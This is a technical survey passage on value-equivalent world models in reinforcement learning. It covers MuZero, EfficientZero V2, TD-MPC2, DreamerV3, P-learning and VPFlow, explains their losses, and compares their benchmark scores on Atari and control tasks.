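The researchers ran the agent with the same settings on 104 tasks, including running, grasping and moving a simulated hand. It did better overall than SAC, the original TD-MPC and DreamerV3 in each of the four collections of tasks. On the hardest grasping task, which involves 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other agents failed to learn with the same amount of training. On ten tasks with images as input, it only matched the best alternatives.

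We can't tell from these results how much the consistency loss contributed, because the ablations removed other parts, such as a step that rescales the latent state to keep training stable. The method's search also works only with continuous actions, which is the opposite of MuZero's limitation. Hansen and colleagues suggest that tree search could replace it in games like Atari.

### New goals

A model that ignores whatever does not affect the reward may fail when the reward changes. In the example with the door and the lights, suppose a new task rewarded the agent for pushing while a certain light was on. The model that kept every light off would predict that the agent could never get any reward.

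Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on new tasks with Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. They used a version of MuZero that searches over a sample of the possible actions. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 77% of attempts at those tasks and 18% of attempts at new ones. Q-learning did worse on both, with 56% and 11%.

Value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks, because training emphasises whatever mattered in the old ones. But adding a reconstruction loss, which makes the model keep details that didn't matter in the old tasks, left the success rate on new tasks almost unchanged at 19%. Part of the problem may be that the training data came from attempts at the old tasks, and that the agent still has to discover what a new task rewards.

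Training on many tasks helps to some extent. Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 agents of different sizes, each on recordings from 80 tasks, with a learned vector to identify each task. The average score rose from 16 out of 100 with a million parameters to 71 with 317 million. They also trained an agent on 70 tasks and then trained it further on ten others. After 20,000 steps on the new tasks, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch.

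Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, worked out when value estimates for several goals determine the environment's dynamics completely. They treat each goal $g$ as a separate reward function. If an agent has learned the values for that goal, then

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s') \,\big]$$

The transition probabilities $P$ are the only unknowns in the Bellman equation here, so each goal gives one linear equation for them. P-learning keeps the values fixed and changes the model until the equation holds for every goal, whereas Q-learning keeps the environment fixed and changes the values.

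The equations add up as they did for the action that led to X, Y or Z, where two value functions were enough to fix all three probabilities. Letcher and colleagues proved how many goals are enough in general, for almost any choice of reward functions:

| Environment | Goals that are enough |
|---|---|
| Every action has a single certain outcome | 1 |
| At most $N$ next states are possible, and the agent knows which | $N-1$ |
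| At most $N$ next states are possible, but the agent does not know which | $2N-1$ |
| Any state can follow any other | The number of states |

In a deterministic environment, one goal is enough because P-learning only has to find the state whose value matches. This fails if two states have the same value. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, all squares three moves away have the same value, so the values don't determine which of them a move leads to. Adding a little random noise to the rewards would give them different values.

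Knowing the values for more policies or discount factors can't generally replace knowing them for more goals. For any number of states from four upward, Letcher and colleagues constructed environments whose dynamics can't be determined from the values for a single reward function, even if those values are known for every policy and discount factor. An agent trained only on one game's score may therefore be unable to learn the game's full dynamics from values alone.

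The tests of P-learning used agents trained with ordinary Q-learning methods. In three increasingly random versions of the Four Rooms grid, 1, 4 and 20 goals respectively were enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the agent trained on only four target positions. Its value estimates were fairly inaccurate, yet the extracted model was very accurate. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal for new goals, including reaching a given rotation speed, which was not part of any training reward.

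This weakens the claim that learning from values must discard the dynamics, but it doesn't directly show that MuZero's model retains them. A network's value estimates contain errors, and P-learning can pick the wrong next state if those errors are larger than the differences in value between states. Many of these differences would be tiny in an Atari game with a vast number of screens. The experiments used small tasks, and Letcher and colleagues say that P-learning is not a substitute for model-based methods.

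### Reading the latent states

Because nothing ties MuZero's simulated latent states to real ones, it is hard to see which futures a search has considered. *Visualizing MuZero Models* demonstrated this on MountainCar, a task in which a car must climb a hill. It compared two latent paths for the same successful run. One came from encoding every real state, and the other from encoding only the first state and letting the dynamics function produce the rest from the same actions. The two paths passed through completely different regions of the latent space.

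Ye and colleagues found the same separation in Atari. They froze EfficientZero's network and trained a decoder to redraw the screen. The decoder could redraw the current screen whether or not the agent had trained with the consistency loss, but it could redraw predicted screens only if the agent had.

The MountainCar researchers suspected that the separation also hurts learning, because the network cannot apply what it learns about encoded states to predicted ones. They tried adding a consistency loss and, separately, a decoder that had to reproduce the real state. On MountainCar, where the only reward is at the top of the hill, both helped the agent learn faster, the consistency loss more so, though all versions eventually reached the same score. Neither helped on CartPole, which gives a reward at every step. Farquhar and colleagues had similarly found that a consistency loss did not help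 on Seaquest.

The agents also played MountainCar with a real observation only every few steps, relying on the model's predictions in between. All versions still solved the task with an observation every ten steps, although they had trained on sequences of three. One version with the consistency loss managed 200 steps without an observation. Each of these results comes from a single training run, but they show that a model can be accurate enough for control over many steps even when its predicted latent states look nothing like the encoded ones.

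### Do the added losses abandon value equivalence?

The consistency loss mostly supplements value equivalence. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) puts MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 in one class, whose training objective is "Bellman-relevant statistics only". That description fits MuZero, but the other two also learn from the encoding of the next observation.

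The two aims are compatible in principle, because the true model satisfies both. The consistency loss doesn't require the latent state to describe everything on the screen. In the example with the door and the lights, an encoder that records only the door can satisfy it completely. A reconstruction loss would force the model to represent all eight lights, so it departs further from training on value alone. Reconstruction also helped less than the consistency loss in Procgen, although that was only one benchmark.

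The consistency loss rules out some value-equivalent models, such as the one in which day and night each last forever and the rewards are adjusted to give the right values. If the encoder gives day and night different latent states, the loss penalizes predicting that day follows day when the next observation shows night. Grimm and colleagues argued for value equivalence on the grounds that a larger set of valid models gives a small network a better chance of representing one. The Atari 100k results suggest that with little data, finding a good model is a bigger problem than representing one.

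In *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) tried to stay closer to value equivalence. Their agent does not search, but it trains a latent model so that the predicted state gives the same action values as the real one, even if the two state vectors differ. It beat earlier agents that do not search on Atari 100k and a set of control tasks. They also kept SPR's consistency loss, because value estimates early in training are too inaccurate to teach the model much.

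Consistency and value equivalence can conflict when a deterministic model is used to predict random events. If an action leads to X, Y or Z at random, a consistency loss based on squared distance pulls the prediction towards the average of their latent vectors. Value equivalence requires a vector whose value is the average of their values, and the value network may not assign that value to the average vector. Atari games and the usual control simulators are deterministic, so the conflict rarely shows up in these benchmarks.

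## Do value-equivalent models still lead in 2026?

Value-equivalent models still lead modestly on Atari when training data is scarce, but only with an added consistency loss. The lead disappears with more data. DreamerV3, which learns its model by reconstructing its observations, has beaten MuZero's published Atari scores, and several model-free agents now train a latent model without planning with it.

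### EfficientZero V2

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps EfficientZero's model and consistency loss but changes its search and value targets. It uses the Gumbel search described earlier, which samples a few actions and drops the worse ones in rounds. On Atari 100k, it samples 8 actions and runs 16 simulations per move, compared with MuZero's 50.

The same search also handles continuous actions. The agent draws 16 candidate actions, some from its current policy and the rest from a more spread-out version of that policy, so it sometimes tries actions the policy would rarely choose. In tests on control tasks, this search did better with 8 simulations than an earlier sampling version of MuZero's search did with 50.

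EfficientZero used fewer recorded rewards in its value targets for older positions. EfficientZero V2 uses none for old positions and instead takes the average value found by a new search from each one. These search values contain the model's errors, and Wang and colleagues proved a bound on their error that grows with the model's errors. The agent therefore uses five real rewards in its value targets early in training, when the model is poor, and for its newest data, which the current policy has just collected.

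On Atari 100k, EfficientZero V2 outscored BBF, the strongest model-free rival, in 16 of 26 games, but it scored 0 in Freeway, where BBF scored 25.5, and 100 in Private Eye, where the human tester scored 69,571.

Wang and colleagues also ran 20 simulated control tasks with very small budgets, between 50,000 and 200,000 steps. The table of results gives these averages out of 1,000:

- With the body's position and speed as input, EfficientZero V2 scored 723, TD-MPC2 741, SAC 552 and DreamerV3 517.
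- With camera images as input, EfficientZero V2 scored 726 and DreamerV3 499.

EfficientZero V2 got a similar result to TD-MPC2 with far less planning, simulating 32 latent states per decision compared with about 9,200. Each score comes from three training runs. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between EfficientZero V2 and other methods narrowed as the agents got more data. The DreamerV3 results they used also came from one of its small networks, and DreamerV3 learns faster with a larger one.

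### DreamerV3 and learning by reconstruction

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, a descendant of PlaNet. The paper appeared in *Nature* two years after the first preprint.

Its encoder turns each observation into a set of discrete codes, drawn at random from probabilities that the network outputs. A recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions, and a predictor guesses the next codes from that memory alone. A decoder then reconstructs the observation from the memory and the codes. The training loss is

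$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\bar q \,\Vert\, p]\big) + 0.1\,\max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q \,\Vert\, \bar p]\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes given the new observation, and $p$ is the predictor's distribution, computed without that observation. A bar marks the distribution that receives no gradient. $L_{\text{pred}}$ measures the errors in reconstructing the observation and in predicting the reward and whether the episode continues.

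The middle term trains the predictor to match the encoder, much as EfficientZero's consistency loss does. The last term trains the encoder to produce codes that are easy to predict. It can do this by leaving out detail, but in a simple game the detail that matters may be a few pixels. Earlier versions of Dreamer therefore needed a different weight on this term for each kind of image. DreamerV3 uses a small fixed weight of 0.1, and the floor of 1 switches both terms off once the predictions are good enough, so training can then improve the reconstructions.

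Rewards and values vary in size from task to task, as they did for MuZero. DreamerV3 compresses them more strongly, with the function

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which turns 1 into 0.69, 100 into 4.6 and 10,000 into 9.2. The value network outputs probabilities over values spaced exponentially far apart, so a large reward does not produce a large gradient. When the policy trains, the agent divides the returns by their usual range, but it never scales small returns up. Otherwise, in a task with hardly any rewards, it would amplify noise.

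The policy and value function learn from imagined sequences of 16 steps in the latent space. As in PlaNet, the agent does not use the decoder to generate these sequences. During play, it samples each action from its policy without search.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, using one graphics processor per agent. It beat MuZero on the 57 Atari games with 200 million frames. On the 20 control tasks with a million steps, it matched TD-MPC2 when the input was the body's state and beat it when the input was images. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. A player must obtain 12 items in order, and the agent earned a reward the first time it got each one. Every training run found diamonds within 100 million steps, which took nine days. However,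 the researchers sped up block breaking, which normally requires holding a button down for hundreds of steps.

In a test on 14 tasks, the researchers blocked either the reconstruction gradient or the reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state. DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstruction, which is nearly the reverse of MuZero's design. Among the techniques for keeping training stable, the balanced and floored KL terms mattered most.

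In the other test, they trained networks of six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two tasks. Each increase in size raised the score and reduced the experience the agent needed. Value equivalence helps most when a network is too small to represent the whole environment, which is less of a problem at these sizes.

DreamerV3 therefore contradicts the strong version of the usual explanation, that learned models failed on images because they had to predict observations. Predicting observations works when the latent model is good, the losses are well scaled and the network is large. DreamerV3's results do not show that such a model can support deep search, because the agent never predicts more than 16 steps ahead and plans only during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that even 16 steps is too far, because errors build up with each step.

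*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, describes Dreamer 4, which learns inside a larger and more accurate world model than its predecessor did. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data.

### Model-free agents with a latent model inside

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a 2023 Q-learning agent that chooses its moves without search. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, list its additions to earlier agents: a much larger network, more updates per step, weight decay, periodic resets of part of the network, and a number of real rewards per target that changes during training. BBF also uses SPR's loss, so it trains a latent transition function much like EfficientZero's, but uses it only to improve the representation.

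Feigenbaum and colleagues found that widening BBF's network from about 39 million to 210 million parameters lowered its interquartile mean on Atari 100k from 84% to 72%. They then used five separate BBF networks, with a similar number of parameters in total, and averaged their value estimates, which reduces the noise in the training targets. This agent, MeanQ-BBF, reached 96%. It needed about eight times as much computing time as BBF, compared with 14 times for the widened BBF.

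MR.Q, from 2025, is another model-free agent that learns its features from a latent model and its values by Q-learning. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares it with other agents on Atari 100k. In the first nine games alphabetically, Alien to Chopper Command, MR.Q scored higher than DreamerV3 in three and lower in six. BBF's published scores are higher than MR.Q's in all nine.

DreamerV3 also stayed ahead of a similar agent at 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual 200 million. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) tested ULD, a model-free agent that uses features from latent dynamics. Nine of the games alphabetically from Alien to Berzerk have scores for both agents, and DreamerV3 scored higher in seven. In Alien, for example, it scored 4,838, against 2,834 for ULD and 1,220 for Rainbow.

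The two families differ less than their names suggest. EfficientZero V2, BBF and MR.Q all learn to predict future latent states, but only EfficientZero V2 plans with the predictions. Measuring how much of its lead over BBF comes from planning would require an experiment that removed search from EfficientZero V2 and changed nothing else.

### A learning rule found by machine

Researchers designed all of these agents' learning rules by hand. In *disco rl*, the project page for a paper in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a rule that a computer discovered. An agent normally learns by reducing a loss that someone wrote as an equation. Here a second neural network, the meta-network, computes the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards.

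The meta-network starts out random, so the agents learn nothing useful from it at first. A large population of agents learns with it, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the agents perform and calculate which changes to the meta-network would have improved their performance. After many rounds, the researchers can use the finished rule to train new agents in other environments.

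The agents also output predictions with no meaning fixed in advance, and the meta-network determines what they represent. Some ended up predicting large rewards and how uncertain the policy would be in the near future. Like a value-equivalent model's predictions, these predictions concern what matters for acting, not what the screen will show. The project page describes neither a latent transition function nor a search at play time, so it does not establish that the agent keeps a latent action model like Muesli's.

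Disco57, the rule discovered on the 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean of 1,386% on them, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper. The rule also worked on games not used to discover it. Disco103, discovered in more varied environments, was stronger.

### The scores side by side

The table lists the agents with overall Atari scores. The Atari 100k medians and means come from Wang and colleagues. Their paper gives no interquartile means, so the table's interquartile means for those agents are calculated from the paper's average score in each game.

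| Agent | Kind of model | Search at play time? | Frames per game | Median | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Value-equivalent, with consistency loss | yes | 400,000 | 129% | 243% | 126% |
| EfficientZero | Value-equivalent, with consistency loss | yes | 400,000 | 109% | 195% | 104% |
| BBF | Latent model, for training only | no | 400,000 | 92% | 225% | 108% |
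| MeanQ-BBF | Five latent models, for training only | no | 400,000 | not given | not given | 96% |
| DreamerV3 | Trained by reconstruction | no | 400,000 | 49% | 112% | 58% |
| MuZero | Value-equivalent | yes | 400,000 | 23% | 56% | 28% |
| MuZero | Value-equivalent | yes | 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% | not given |
| Muesli | Value-equivalent, for training only | no | 200 million | 1,041% | not given | not given |
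| MEME | None | no | 200 million | 848% | not given | not given |
| Disco57 | Not specified | none described | not given | not given | not given | 1,386% |

Scores at 400,000 frames and at 200 million frames measure different things, so only rows with the same number of frames can be compared. Even those rows differ in several details.

BBF appears to be better than its improved successor, MeanQ-BBF, because the two rows use different settings. BBF does best with eight updates per step, but Feigenbaum and colleagues ran both agents with two to save computation, and BBF then reached only 84%. MeanQ-BBF's 96% is therefore a gain over BBF under equal conditions, but not a new record.

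Wang and colleagues' overall scores for EfficientZero V2 don't match its scores in the individual games, which give a mean of 268% and a median of 123%. EfficientZero V2 is ahead of BBF on either set of figures. Their DreamerV3 results come from an early version and leave out one game, Up N Down. Newer DreamerV3 results in *NASDAQ* are very different in some games, such as Chopper Command (2,222 instead of 420) and Breakout (10 instead of 31).

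Test conditions also vary between papers. Hafner and colleagues consider EfficientZero's scores hard to compare with DreamerV3's because EfficientZero restarts levels early, which gives it more varied data from the same number of frames. They ran their own 200-million-frame tests with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. The 2019 MuZero tests instead used random idle moves at the start. Hafner and colleagues also had to rely on published scores for MuZero, because DeepMind never released its code.

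How a paper summarises a training run can also change the ranking. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) uses each agent's final score and notes that some earlier work used the best score from the run. Its model-free agent, which has a memory, beat DreamerV3 at Beam Rider by 110,521 to 37,073 and lost at Centipede by 60,648 to 554,553. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with Wayfarer, an agent that learns its own multi-step skills, on ten difficult games. When the researchers averaged scores over all 200 million frames instead of the last 10%, Wayfarer's relative position improved, and it matched or beat DreamerV3 on every overall measure.

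Disco57's score has a different problem. The rule was discovered by computer on the same 57 games, and the frames used to discover it do not count towards any agent's budget. Hand-designed rules have a milder form of this advantage, since researchers have tuned them on Atari for years. The tests on unfamiliar games are better evidence of the rule's quality.

### Planning with values alone

EfficientZero V2 gave up training on value alone, but *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, October 2026) returned to it. The paper studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings to reach any goal state a user chooses. The recordings contain no rewards, and the agents cannot collect more data.

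Recordings like these supply value targets almost for free. Any later state in a recording can serve as a goal for an earlier one, because the recording shows how to get there. If every step before the goal costs 1 and the goal is $d$ steps away, the return is

$$R(d) = -\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is −9.6 for a goal 10 steps away and −63.4 for one 100 steps away. These numbers are known, so the agent doesn't need to build its targets from its own value estimates, whereas MuZero does in Atari.

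VPFlow encodes the current state and the goal, and applies its dynamics function to the recorded actions. After each simulated step, it compares the predicted value with the return from the corresponding real state. It has no decoder or consistency loss, a design that Hu and Xu base on the value equivalence principle.

VPFlow chooses actions by searching over the random numbers fed into a policy trained to imitate the recordings. The policy turns each set of numbers into a short sequence of actions. This keeps the search close to behaviour in the model's training data, much as the policy prior does in MuZero, and gives the planner fewer chances to exploit the model's errors.

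Hu and Xu tested it on 30 datasets of movement and object-handling tasks. On the 17 with the body's state as input, it succeeded in 63.2% of attempts, against 32.9% for the best of the simpler model-free methods, excluding those that plan at two levels. On the 13 with images as input, the success rates were 37.6% and 27.5%. It also beat TD-MPC2 and two other planners that learn to predict latent states.

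The model's predicted latent states were far from the encoded real ones, with an error orders of magnitude larger than in a version that also learned to predict the encoded states. The more accurate version succeeded less often. In EfficientZero, by contrast, removing the consistency loss had lowered scores sharply.

The difference probably comes from how much information the value targets contain. An Atari agent has one reward function, which is often zero for long stretches, while VPFlow gets a useful target for every pair of states in the same recording. Letcher and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since values for enough different goals can determine the dynamics completely. One weakness of VPFlow's targets is that they measure how long the recorded behaviour took, so if a robot wandered for 40 steps to reach a place 10 steps away, the target is the value of a 40-step trip.

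### Value equivalence in other fields

Value equivalence has also spread beyond game-playing agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a value-aware model as one that is deliberately wrong about most observations but correct about values. Economists often use models they know are simplified, and value equivalence gives them a precise way to say which simplifications are harmless. The survey also covers value-targeted regression, which trains a model on value targets and, under standard assumptions, learns about as efficiently as leading methods with theoretical guarantees. Tian and colleagues brought MuZero's way of learning into control theory.

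In work on large world models, value equivalence serves mainly as a standard for judging models. Yu and colleagues count at least six kinds of system that researchers now call world models, from predictors of future video to generators of training data for robots. A model that produces convincing video may be good enough for some of these uses but useless for planning. Yu and colleagues propose that researchers state in advance which policies, values and outcomes a model must get right, then test those. Their tests include checking whether policies rank in the same order in the model as in the real environment, and measuring how far a planner can exploit the model's errors.

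Value equivalence applies strictly only where someone has defined a set of rewards or values, and elsewhere it is an analogy. Many large models learn from video without any rewards, so value equivalence is undefined for them until someone specifies a task. Oh's tutorial presents reuse across tasks as a main advantage of not tying a model to one task. A model trained on many goals, like VPFlow's, shares part of that advantage.
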